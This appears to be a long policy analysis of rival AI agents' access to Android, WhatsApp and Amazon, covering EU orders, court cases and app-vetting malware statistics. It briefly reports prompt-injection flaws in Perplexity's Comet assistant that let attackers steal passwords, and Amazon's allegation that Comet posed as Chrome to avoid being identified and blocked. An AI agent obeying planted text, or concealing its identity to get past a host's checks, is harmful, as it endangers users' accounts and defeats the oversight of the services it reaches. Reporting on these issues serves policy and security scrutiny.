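The European Commission published its draft on 27 April 2026 and took comments until 13 May. According to the Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, the draft would have given all apps equal access to the features, whether the user or the manufacturer had installed the apps, without more cumbersome settings or extra friction. The July text adds certification for the five restricted features, on top of the user's consent. Google's executives acknowledge "positive progress" since the draft, presumably referring to this change.

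The final text also gave Google more time, moving most of the draft's early 2027 deadlines to August. Ribera Martínez suspects that talks between Google and the Commission during the consultation led to the delay. The delay also gives time to set up the certification scheme, which could hardly have been running by early 2027.

Outsiders will see less of Google's progress under the order than they would have under the draft. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of five kinds of report, including a monthly one. Google now has to supply a public version only of the final report on each feature, and of the others if the Commission asks. The shopping firm might therefore not learn that an interface is late or incomplete until it tries to use it.

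The Commission also loosened some of the technical instructions. For wake words, the draft would have required Google to create or open an API through which developers could register their sound models. The July text requires Google to let developers register these models but doesn't specify how. Google still has to publish complete and accurate documentation for any API relevant to the order.

One weakness dates from the draft order on Android. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*, also by Ribera Martínez, points out that the draft specified the technical components of wake-word detection but set no performance figures for it. The 2025 decision on connected devices, by contrast, set explicit figures for the delay and bandwidth of a Wi-Fi feature that Apple had to open. Ribera Martínez allows that AI performance may be harder to express in numbers. That is true of how well an agent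 reasons, but the time between a spoken phrase and the agent's response is as easy to measure as a Wi-Fi delay.

### Google's objection that too much escapes vetting

Kleidermacher and Liderman published their criticism on 5 August 2026, three weeks after the order. They welcome certification for some features but are alarmed that it does not cover ambient data. They say the order makes Google give any unvetted app continuous, hidden access to the microphone, camera and screen, which is exactly what malware makers want.

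They are right on the main point, since the Commission's list of restricted features does not include ambient data. The word "hidden" is more doubtful, because rivals must follow the same rules on consent and awareness as Google, so their access should be no better hidden than Gemini's. Apps can already ask for the microphone and camera. The order adds a continuous stream on the same terms as Google's own services, and a user who agreed to it may well have forgotten three months later.

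The omission is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the list. Context-aware intelligence is restricted, apparently because it uses the screen and sensors to work out what the user is doing. But an app that failed certification for it could take the raw stream from the same sources, analyse it with its own model and keep that model running in the background. None of those three features requires certification. The app might lack the best places on the screen to display suggestions, but an app built for spying would not need to display them.

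Google could still try to limit ambient data under the general integrity exception, but under the Commission's 2025 reading, that exception doesn't cover privacy harms that leave Android intact. The remaining protection is data protection law, under which authorities can punish the app's maker only after the recording, and only if they can find the maker.

Google's other main objection is that the order would expose users to scams. Kleidermacher and Liderman say it requires a mechanism that lets users bypass certification entirely and give screen automation to any app. They argue that scammers would talk people through it. They cite $442 billion in worldwide scam losses in one year. Most of that has nothing to do with agents, but someone who can persuade a pensioner to transfer her savings can probably persuade her to change a setting first.

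Other accounts do not clearly confirm that such a bypass exists. Ribera Martínez writes that a rival cannot match Gemini's most compelling functions until it is certified, which would be wrong if users could approve an uncertified rival themselves. The European Commission says that Google may limit access to providers that meet the conditions, but also that users can always give explicit consent, for any feature. That could mean that consent is required in addition to certification, or that it can replace certification.

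Much depends on whether users can bypass certification. If they can, certification would mainly warn users about uncertified assistants rather than block them, and most of the protection would depend on how stern the warnings were. A bypass would also greatly weaken the complaint that Google can keep competitors out, since a refused firm could still ask its customers to turn the feature on themselves. Without a bypass, Google loses one of its best arguments, and a certifier's mistake does the firm far more harm.

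The executives also say that the field is too young for outside certifiers to work unsupervised. The European standards body ETSI published its baseline security standard for AI only in December 2025, and they describe it as too high-level for the particular risks of agents. Google would therefore let outside experts contribute assessments but keep the final decision. The shortage of standards is a real difficulty, but Google has no settled measure of a safe agent either. It has better data on attacks against Android, but it also has a product to protect.

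Twelve security specialists signed the post. Google calls them independent, though some work for companies that test or certify products, such as DEKRA, Applus+ Laboratories and TrustCB, and could gain business from stricter vetting. Those companies would also gain business from outside certification, so their interests do not fully match Google's. In the post, the specialists call for closer consultation with security experts, which is a milder demand than stopping the order.

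The European Commission's press release for the order, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), promises "robust safeguards" for privacy, device integrity and security. Certification partly supports that promise for the features that let an agent act, as long as no bypass undermines it, but the promise is much harder to defend for ambient data.

### The objection that a competitor holds the gate

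Ribera Martínez worries that the order gives Google back too much discretion. The restricted features are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a rival, because they let an agent perceive what is happening on the phone and act on it. Google writes the terms under which competitors get these features, can assess the applications itself, and approves the other assessors.

Restricting the dangerous features while sparing the valuable ones would be hard, because the same abilities make an agent both useful and dangerous. An agent that can order groceries from any app can also order the wrong ones. So the overlap she identifies does not show that the Commission chose badly. Her point about Google's many roles is stronger. The Commission will comment on the draft terms, but it describes this as a consultation and does not mention a power to approve them. If Google published final terms that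 suited Gemini, the Commission would have to enforce the law afterwards, and the shopping firm would have to wait in the meantime.

She also says the criteria are untestable. The Commission can check whether Google has opened an API by reading its documentation and calling it, but has no similar way to check whether an agent is "adequately hardened". A person therefore has to review the decision, which is slower and less consistent. If Google turned down the shopping firm on this ground, both the firm and the Commission would struggle to prove Google wrong.

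Google must still turn paragraph 125 into precise terms. These could define "adequately hardened" as a maximum rate of successful attacks in a published set of tests, which could also be run on Gemini. But the quoted wording doesn't guarantee such a limit, and Google has little reason to volunteer a number that would let rivals prove they had passed. The comments on the draft terms in early 2027 are probably the best chance to get one.

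Her wider criticism is about supervision. She borrows a distinction that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew in 1984 between police patrols and fire alarms. A regulator on patrol looks for violations itself, while one that relies on fire alarms gives outsiders the information to spot violations and waits for them to complain, which takes fewer resources and covers more activity. Public reports and fixed APIs work as alarms because any developer can compare what Google promised with what the phone does. The July text has fewer of both, so the Commission will have to test for itself whether rivals get what Gemini gets, and she doubts that it has the staff.

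The looser wording has some merit. A duty to produce an equal result covers even an API that matches its documentation but runs too slowly to be useful. The European Commission says it deliberately left the technical implementation open, and a list of required interfaces would soon be out of date. But requiring an equal result is only worthwhile if someone can measure it. A few performance figures would have let developers report shortfalls without tying Google to a particular design. Google must report regularly to the Commission over the next two years, but its rivals will not see most of that reporting.

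Google and Ribera Martínez both think that nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an agent is safe, but they draw different conclusions about who should decide. Google concludes that it should be the party with the most data, while Ribera Martínez concludes that the decision should not be left to the party that gains most from a refusal. An independent certifier with a public test would address both concerns, but the order does not create such a test.

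### Whether anyone will use the access

Daring Fireball predicts that Google will most likely build everything the order requires and no major agent provider will adopt it. Apple built interfaces for outside browser engines to comply with the DMA, but so far nobody has used them to release a browser engine on the iPhone, because Europe alone was not a big enough market to justify the work.

The precedent is serious, but connecting an existing agent to new Android functions should take less work than building and maintaining a browser engine for one region. Agent providers also have more to gain. Screen automation would let their agents operate apps they otherwise could not, while a new browser engine would mostly have shown people the same web pages.

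The blog also considers whether Google might comply by removing Gemini's deep integration from Android in the EU. It identifies no case of Apple removing a feature that Europeans already had, and leaves open whether the order would permit Google to do so. Delays to new functions are more likely, because rivals must get each addition to the 11 features at the same time as Gemini. Google therefore cannot release an addition in Europe until the version for rivals is ready.

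The order leaves Google some oversight of rival agents. Agents must meet eligibility conditions, and Google may set rules on background execution, for example to restrict agents that drain the battery, as long as the rules are objective and apply equally to its own apps. Some of the blog's alarm comes from reading the order as removing all such oversight.

### Alphabet's court action

Alphabet and Google Ireland challenged the order at the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026, in case T-639/26. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, they want the Court to annul the order in full or in part. In a partial annulment, the Court might, for example, strike out the rules on ambient data and leave those on screen automation and its certification in place.

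Google says the order would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Sood reports that Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, used the phrase "irreversible harm" about a separate order that makes Google share search data with rivals, which the company is also challenging.

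The Commission's narrow reading of integrity is an obstacle to the security argument, but that reading is harder to defend here than it was against Apple, because the Android order itself lets Google impose privacy and security standards. Google can ask why privacy and security concerns justify certification for screen automation but not for a live microphone feed. Any answer would have to be in the full decision, which contains the Commission's reasons. When Ribera Martínez wrote in July, the Commission had published the 32 pages of measures but not that decision.

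As of 2 December 2026, Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case listed no draft certification terms, or anything else, after the court action. Google does not have to publish the draft terms until February. A judgment is probably much further off. The General Court took about 32 months to decide Apple's challenge to its designation, and at that pace the court would rule on the Android order in the spring of 2029, after every deadline in the order had passed.

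## Messaging services and online shops that refuse outside agents

Many people will use AI agents outside the operating system, for example by chatting with one in a messaging app or sending one to an online shop. Article 6(7) of the DMA, the basis of the Android order, covers operating systems and virtual assistants, so it gives an agent provider no claim against a messaging service or a shop. In late 2025 Meta barred rival chatbots from WhatsApp, and Amazon sued to keep a shopping agent out of its customers' accounts. Each company has since lost an important ruling, but neither ruling set up a way to check whether an agent is safe.

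### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

Businesses use the WhatsApp for Business API to connect their systems to WhatsApp, so that an online travel agent, for example, can talk to customers there. Until October 2025 Meta's terms placed no limits on AI assistants. WhatsApp users could chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, as Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, recalled in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

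Meta changed WhatsApp's terms on 15 October 2025 to restrict AI providers whenever AI was the primary service on offer, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. A travel agent could still use a chatbot to handle bookings, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. From 15 January 2026, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp. It would have been hard to tell whether the terms restricted the small shopping firm, because its only product is an AI agent but that agent does only one job.

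The Italian Competition Authority acted first. It was already investigating whether Meta had abused its market position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It widened that case to include the new terms and imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply while a case continues (Wolters Kluwer, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*). The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and warned Meta in February that it might also impose interim measures.

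On 4 March 2026 Meta allowed rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission said in April that the fee amounted to another ban, and it extended its case to Italy, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October, when access was free. Meta had five working days to comply and risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it does not, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

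General-purpose assistants are therefore entitled to free access for now, but it is less clear whether they all have it in practice. Some weeks after the order, the law firm Steptoe noted that nobody had publicly confirmed that Meta had restored access. Meta said in June that it would appeal. The Commission had published its full decision by late October. Its main investigation has no deadline.

### Meta's arguments about load, purpose and price

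Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had given them meaningful access again. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The argument about technical pressures is plausible, but the ban was poorly matched to them. People may chat with a general-purpose assistant for an hour but ask a travel agent only a few questions about a booking. Still, the load on Meta's systems depends on how many messages a business handles, while the ban depended on what the business sold. It shut out a chatbot with 500 users and admitted a retailer whose chatbot served millions. A cap on messages would have dealt with the load directly. Ribera also pointed out that the order requires no new engineering, only what Meta was doing until January. This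 is decent evidence that the systems could cope then, but not that they could cope with three more years of growth.

The wording of the ban also implies that the interface exists to help businesses serve their customers, not to distribute chatbots. Meta publicly objected that the order lets OpenAI and other giants use a "paid-for" product for free, at the expense of the European companies that pay (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That objection is reasonable for OpenAI, which can afford a fee, but the complaints came from smaller companies, including the makers of Poke and a French start-up called Agentik (The News International, 2026, *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order also restores free terms that Meta itself had chosen.

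A fee could have been a reasonable answer to the load, since heavy users would pay for the capacity they used, but that depends on the amount. Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but, as Chan notes, gave no details, so outsiders could not tell from her remarks how it compared with Meta's costs. Even at one cent per message, the shopping firm would pay €1 million a day if its agent exchanged ten messages for each of its ten million daily tasks. Meta would have no equivalent expense for Meta AI, because it would be paying the fee to itself.

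Security hardly features in the public record of this case. Meta's reported arguments concern capacity and cost, and a chatbot on WhatsApp generally sees only the messages people send it. The commercial motive is easier to see. According to The Irish Times (2026), Ribera said that Meta seemed to want to use WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant, and Meta launched an AI agent for WhatsApp's business customers only days before the order.

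### How ordinary competition law differs from the DMA

The Commission brought the WhatsApp case under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. It therefore has to define a market, show that Meta dominates it, and show that Meta's conduct harms competition. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that duties under the DMA apply to designated gatekeepers whatever effect their conduct has on a given market. The Commission therefore did not have to prove that Google dominates a market for AI agents before ordering it to open Android.

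To issue an interim order, the Commission needs only to find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It found that WhatsApp appeared to have dominated consumer communication apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. It described the abuse as Meta refusing outsiders access to infrastructure that it had developed for them and had previously let them use.

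Because of that history, the Commission could order Meta to restore its old terms without designing a new interface. A messaging service that had never admitted an AI assistant would have no old terms to restore, and the theory of abuse would be harder to apply. Article 6(7), by contrast, requires Google to open functions that only its own services have ever used.

How quickly the Commission acts depends on whether it uses its interim powers. The WhatsApp order came six months after the investigation opened, about as long as the Android proceedings took. But the Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, and Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) calls the power "historically underused". Without interim measures, a company may have to wait for the full infringement investigation, which takes almost four years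 on average, according to *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026). Ribera has said the Commission will use interim measures again in similar circumstances.

Hausfeld suggests the Commission could arguably have used the DMA here, because WhatsApp is a designated service and the law restricts self-preferencing (favouring one's own products). But that rule concerns ranking, indexing and crawling, so it does not fit an outright ban well. Ribera said of a similar investigation into Google that ordinary competition law was "much more effective".

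The WhatsApp order restores the old terms for every general-purpose assistant but, unlike the Android order, contains no vetting procedure. If an assistant began sending users links to a scam, Meta would have to act under its ordinary business terms. Meta might then be accused of using those terms as a pretext, and the Commission would decide afterwards who was right. This is probably tolerable for a chatbot that only answers messages, but would be much less so for an agent that can spend money from a customer's account.

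### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. If the user has logged in to Amazon, the assistant can work inside their account.

Amazon and Perplexity had clashed before, in November 2024, over a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" that placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts managed by Perplexity. In a cease-and-desist letter sent on 31 October, Amazon (2025) said that customers had risked trouble with returns because the purchases belonged to someone else's account. Days later Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent.

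Amazon's first complaint was about identification. A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a short line of text called a user-agent string. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's allegation that Comet passed itself off as Google Chrome instead.

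Amazon argues in its complaint, which the technology blog Educated Guesswork quotes, that agents inside password-protected accounts pose risks to customers, and that it needs to know which visitors are agents to control those risks. As evidence, Amazon cited published research on Comet. Between August and October 2025, researchers at Brave and LayerX found flaws that let attackers steal passwords and private data through prompt injection, according to PPC Land. The flaws are real, although Brave makes a browser that competes with Perplexity's.

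Those findings show that Comet was vulnerable, but not that anyone had used it to steal from an Amazon customer. Perplexity pressed this point on appeal, arguing that after eight months of the assistant's operation, Amazon had produced no statement from a dissatisfied customer, no survey and no data on lost sales (MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* quotes the brief). This is a fair criticism of Amazon's claim that its reputation would suffer. The lack of evidence is less reassuring about security, because a shop will struggle to trace a bad order to an agent that looks like Chrome.

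Perplexity says Amazon's real motive is commercial. In a post that Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes, it accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads" and sponsored results, which an agent can ignore. It also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon disputes that advertising is behind the lawsuit.

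But Amazon's position goes beyond security. In a public statement, it said that agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate", as food delivery apps do with restaurants. That principle would let Amazon turn away an agent that identified itself and passed every security test. Amazon also complained of a "significantly degraded" shopping experience and said that Comet did not let users shop for the best prices. Customers can judge most of these complaints for themselves, but they cannot easily tell whether an agent resists prompt injection.

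### What the American courts decided

Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's authorisation, and treated these as separate requirements. She relied on a 2016 appeals court ruling against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that the court held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have willingly shared their passwords. Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The order never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

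On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, because the user's browser requests each page from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive only screenshots and never contact Amazon directly. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

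Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry association supported the request, saying the ruling left it unclear when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit returns to Chesney's court, and in the meantime the injunction no longer blocks Comet.

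The judges did not decide whether Comet is safe, and stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Their reasoning depends on where the software runs. Ropes & Gray warns that an agent which contacts a shop's servers directly might get a different result, so the ruling may not protect Meta's Muse, which browses from a virtual computer. The shopping firm's agent would be closer to Comet if it operated a supermarket's app on the customer's own phone. Where an agent runs has little to do with how dangerous it is, since text planted in a product description can mislead either kind.

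Amazon can also still keep agents out by other means. The ruling does not require it to admit anyone, and a footnote preserves its right to regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can be effective. The data company hiQ won a well-known CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022, but it later lost on breach of contract and accepted a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages. A shop could also enforce its terms against the people who use agents. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks where the ruling leaves those users legally. Amazon may be reluctant to enforce its terms against them because they are also its customers.

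The dispute over identification would be easier to settle if agents had a right of access. On Android, an agent that identifies itself and meets the conditions must get access, so its developer has little reason to hide it. Amazon might block an agent that identifies itself, so Perplexity has a commercial reason to keep Comet inconspicuous, and Amazon loses information it could use to stop a hijacked agent. A law could require agents to identify themselves and let shops refuse them only on stated safety grounds, but the appeals court was interpreting a hacking statute and could not create such a rule.

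## How phones and computers check outside software, and what the record shows

Makers of operating systems have checked outside software for years, while shops have only begun to argue about how an outside agent should identify itself. The shopping firm's agent reaches a phone as an app, so it goes through these checks before anyone considers it for screen automation. The record of these checks is also the best available evidence of how much vetting protects users and how hosts behave when they vet their competitors.

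### The checks an app meets before and after it runs

For most of the PC's history, anyone could write or install a program, and nobody checked it before it ran. Antivirus software looked for malware afterwards. When Apple opened the App Store in July 2008, iPhone owners could install only apps that Apple had approved. Android by default installed apps only from Google's store, but a setting called "unknown sources" let users install them from anywhere else, which is known as sideloading. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), a study of how unwanted apps reach Android phones, reports that Android replaced that setting in August 2017 with a separate permission for each app that installs others. Users could then let a browser install apps without also letting a game do so.

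A platform can first check who the developer is by asking for a name, a government ID and a fee. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compares Google's version to the ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. Knowing who made an app makes it harder for a banned developer to return under another name and gives the police a starting point for an investigation. It does not show whether the app is dangerous. The check also works less well against developers with several identities. Kotzias and colleagues found one that published through at least six Google Play accounts with different names, so losing one account would not stop it from using the others.

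The next check is code signing. The developer signs the app with a private key, a long secret number, and the phone uses a matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered the file since. Android also accepts an update only if the same key signed it, so a criminal cannot replace a banking app with a doctored version. But a valid signature doesn't show what the signer intends. On Android, nearly all developers issue their own certificates, and some sign with test keys whose private halves are included in Android's source code, which anyone can download. Kotzias and colleagues found apps signed with such publicly available keys on 1.83 million of the 12 million phones they studied. Apple issues the certificates for its own systems, so it can revoke a developer's certificate and stop that developer's apps from opening.

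A store then reviews the app. Automated tools compare its code with known malware, list the permissions it requests and may run it in isolation to see what it does. Human reviewers are better at noticing a fake copy of a bank's app, or a torch app that wants the user's contacts. But they have little time. Apple's store receives 100,000 submissions a week, according to Schneier's *Letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee on App Stores* (2022). Split equally among 500 reviewers working 40 hours a week, that would allow 12 minutes per submission. Reviewers also see only what the developer submits. In August 2020 Apple approved a version of the game Fortnite in which its maker, Epic Games, had hidden its own payment system. Epic then switched the system on from its servers.

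Notarisation is a lighter check for software that developers distribute outside the official store. Apple introduced it on the Mac in 2018 and has required it by default since 2019. The developer uploads the program, Apple automatically scans it for malicious content and faulty signatures, and the Mac checks for Apple's approval when the user first opens the program. In August 2020 security researchers discovered that Apple had notarised Shlayer, a common kind of Mac adware. Apple quickly stopped that version by revoking its approval, but two days later the attackers were distributing a newly notarised one.

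Apple brought notarisation to the iPhone in March 2024, when it had to allow outside stores in the EU, and added a human review to the automated scan. The iPhone version gives Apple more room for judgement. In July 2024, according to Epic, Apple twice refused to notarise the competing Epic Games Store because its "install" button and a label about in-app purchases looked too much like Apple's own. Apple approved the store after Epic complained publicly. A rule against lookalike stores has a security purpose because such stores can deceive people, but few iPhone users would have mistaken Epic's store for Apple's.

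The last check continues after installation. According to Google's security report for 2018, Android's built-in scanner, Google Play Protect, examines every app on a phone regardless of its source. Such a scanner can catch an app that reviewers passed, once somebody has recognised it as harmful elsewhere. Malware writers respond by producing thousands of slightly different versions. Scanners also raise false alarms, because honest developers and criminals use some of the same tools to disguise their code. An outside antivirus app can only ask the user to remove what it finds, and it cannot remove apps that came with the phone's system.

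All of these checks examine a program or its maker, but an agent that passes them may still do harm because of text it reads long afterward.

### Android's identity check moves beyond the store

Until this autumn, a developer who avoided Google Play could distribute an Android app without telling Google who they were. On 30 September 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, Google began requiring verified developers for apps from seven participating stores, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule goes worldwide from January 2027 and will extend to every source of apps, including direct downloads, over the following months. By August 2027, when Google must open Android to rival agents, it will probably know who made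 almost every agent that applies.

To register, developers must pay a fee, agree to Google's terms and conditions, and provide a government ID, evidence of their signing key and a list of their apps' identifiers, according to the campaign Keep Android Open. Students and hobbyists can skip the fee and the ID if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices. Google reports that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs.

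People can still install an unregistered app, but Google has made it slow. They have to turn on an option in the developer settings, authenticate themselves, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow such installs for seven days or indefinitely. Installing from a computer with Android's debugging tool avoids the wait. The delay targets scammers who keep a victim on a call and talk them through each step, because few can keep up the pressure until the next day. A similar delay would suit screen automation. If the Android order lets users approve an uncertified agent, a day's wait would address much of Google's concern about scams without shutting the agent out.

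The loudest objection has come from F-Droid, a catalogue of free, open-source apps. F-Droid checks that each app was built from its published source code and that nobody has tampered with it, so it considers the developer's real identity irrelevant, according to heise's *F-Droid*. It cannot register apps in their developers' names or force volunteers to register, and in September 2025 it predicted that the rule would end the project. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, because a user who chooses the indefinite option has to wait only once. Still, some people will give up at the developer settings, and losing them would hurt a catalogue run by volunteers.

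F-Droid's method is a serious alternative to an identity check because it gives outsiders something they can verify. It protects users from hidden alterations, but somebody still has to read the code to find a flaw. It would do little for the shopping firm, whose language model runs on the firm's own servers, where no user can inspect it.

Others object to the power that a central register gives Google. The digital rights group EFF argues that governments will use any gate to block things they dislike. Its example is ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting US immigration officers, which Apple removed at least partly because of threats from the US government. Google soon removed similar apps from its own store. Developers of tools for evading censorship may also have good reason to hide their names from a company that governments can compel to reveal them. In an open letter, Keep Android Open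 (2026) argues that sandboxing, warnings, Play Protect and signing already suffice. F-Droid wrote that it did not believe the rule "is motivated by security", in a post that Tesio shared with a mailing list (*F-Droid and Google's Developer Registration Decree*). Better malware figures would help settle whether the existing protections suffice, but they would not resolve EFF's objection, which would apply even if the register worked perfectly.

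EFF also notes that Google announced the register while it was fighting a court order to stop penalising developers who use rival stores. Epic Games had sued Google, and in December 2023 a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised app distribution on Android. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play and to give them access to its catalogue of apps for three years. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. The two companies later settled and asked the judge to replace much of the order with a programme for registered stores.

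Donato's original order dealt with security in more detail than the DMA does. Google could screen the rival stores and their apps, but only with measures comparable to those it already used for apps on Google Play. If anyone challenged a measure, Google had to prove that it was strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. Google could charge for screening, but no more than its actual costs. Disputes went first to a three-member technical committee. Epic and Google each chose one member, and those two chose the third. Under the European order on Android, Google appoints the body that hears appeals, according to Ribera Martínez. A committee like Donato's would suit a refused agent provider better, since its competitor would choose only one of the three members.

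### Where unwanted apps come from

The study by Kotzias and colleagues remains unusually informative because it used data from real phones instead of apps collected from stores. The researchers analyzed records from June to September 2019 from 12 million Android devices running a large security company's software. The records covered 7.9 million apps and often showed which program had installed each one. The researchers called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, which includes malware, such as programs that steal banking passwords, and nuisances like aggressive adware. About 18% of the phones encountered at least one unwanted app in the four months.

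Of the distinct app files installed from Google Play, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from alternative stores and 3.8% from browser downloads. Alternative stores varied widely. The rate was 0.7% for Amazon's store and 0.9% for that of the phone maker Vivo, but 10.5% for the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% for Huawei's. An alternative store can therefore be about as clean as Google Play, but it isn't safe to assume so.

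Those percentages count each file once, whether one person installed it or a million did. To see where most of the harm comes from, one has to count installs. Suppose that people install 100,000 apps and that 1,000 of those installs are unwanted. With the shares that the researchers measured, the main sources would look like this:

| Source | All installs | Unwanted installs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
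| Google Play | 87,200 | 675 | 0.8% |
| Alternative stores | 5,700 | 104 | 1.8% |
| Package installers (mostly manual installs) | 700 | 105 | 15% |
| Software preloaded by phone makers and carriers | 400 | 60 | 15% |

The total of 1,000 is invented, but any other total would give the same ratios between the sources. A manual install is about 19 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play, but Google Play delivers more than six times as many unwanted apps because people use it so much more. Blocking every manual install would prevent at most 105 of the 1,000 unwanted installs, and fewer if some people found the same apps elsewhere. Halving Google Play's rate would prevent about 337. A regulator deciding where to spend money should therefore look mainly at the number of unwanted installs, though someone choosing where to get an app should look at the rate.

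On the phones in the last row, software that manufacturers and carriers had preloaded installed unwanted apps at the same rate as users who installed apps by hand. Kotzias and colleagues think advertising money is the most likely reason. Much of this preloaded software also had system privileges, which made it hard to remove. The finding is awkward for Google, because Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that Google and phone makers should decide which outside agents get deep access, on the grounds that third parties lack the same incentives to keep devices safe. The record shows that phone makers' commercial partnerships do not guarantee careful vetting.

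The figures come from phones owned by one security company's customers, few of them in China, and the data is seven years old. The researchers could trace the installing program for only 24% of installs, but the results barely changed when they applied a cruder method to the full records. They had antivirus reports for 13% of the files and treated the rest as clean, so the true rates are probably higher. Some people who installed an app by hand may have wanted it despite the warnings.

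A high malware rate among manually installed apps also partly reflects demand for pirated software. *ModZoo* (2024) studied Android apps altered by someone other than the developer and found them ten times more likely to be marked as malicious. These apps often offer paid features for free and are not available on Google Play. The rate is therefore weaker evidence about the risk of an agent that a known company offers on its own website.

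### Google's ratios of 50 and 90

Google's own comparison shows a much larger gap. In August 2025 Frey wrote that the company had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. In March 2026 Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times for "sideloaded sources". Neither announcement explains the method, so readers cannot tell whether Google counted apps, installs or infected phones, which countries and months it covered, or whether the ratio rose because of more malware or a different definition.

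The measured risk of outside apps can differ tenfold depending on whether it is counted per phone or per install. Google reported that in 2018, phones with apps from outside Google Play were affected by harmful apps eight times as often as phones that used only Google Play. For some point in the same year, Bayton's *Why you shouldn't install apps from unknown sources* gives a figure of 80 times for the likelihood of installing a harmful app. Both figures can be true. If each outside install is 80 times as risky as one from Google Play, a phone with 100 apps from Google Play and 9 from outside has about eight times the risk of a phone with only the 100 (100 + 9 × 80 = 820, compared with 100).

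A ratio also doesn't show how common the problem is. In 2018 harmful apps affected 0.08% of the phones that used only Google Play. The rate for phones with outside apps was eight times that, or 0.64%, so more than 99% of them were unaffected. A year later, Kotzias and colleagues found malware alone on 11% of phones. Google may have counted what was on a phone at a given moment, while Kotzias and colleagues counted everything that appeared over four months, but a gap this wide suggests that they also defined "harmful" differently.

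Google's count is also less informative if Google used its own scanner. Google removes the malware that its scanner recognises from Google Play, so a count with the same scanner will find little there and will treat any malware it misses as clean. The ratio would then be a useful measure of how thoroughly Google removes malware it already knows about, but weak evidence of how much gets past it. Kotzias and colleagues partly avoided this problem by relying on many companies' antivirus engines. Their figure of 19 times for manual installs supports Google's claim that sideloading is much riskier, though not that it is 90 times riskier.

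Even if the ratio of 90 is correct, it does not show that identity checks reduce malware. Google says the checks have helped on Google Play since 2023, but it has given no figures for how much. The first four countries where the rule applies could provide such figures. If infections from sideloaded apps fall more there than in similar countries where the rule does not yet apply, that would be much better evidence than the ratio.

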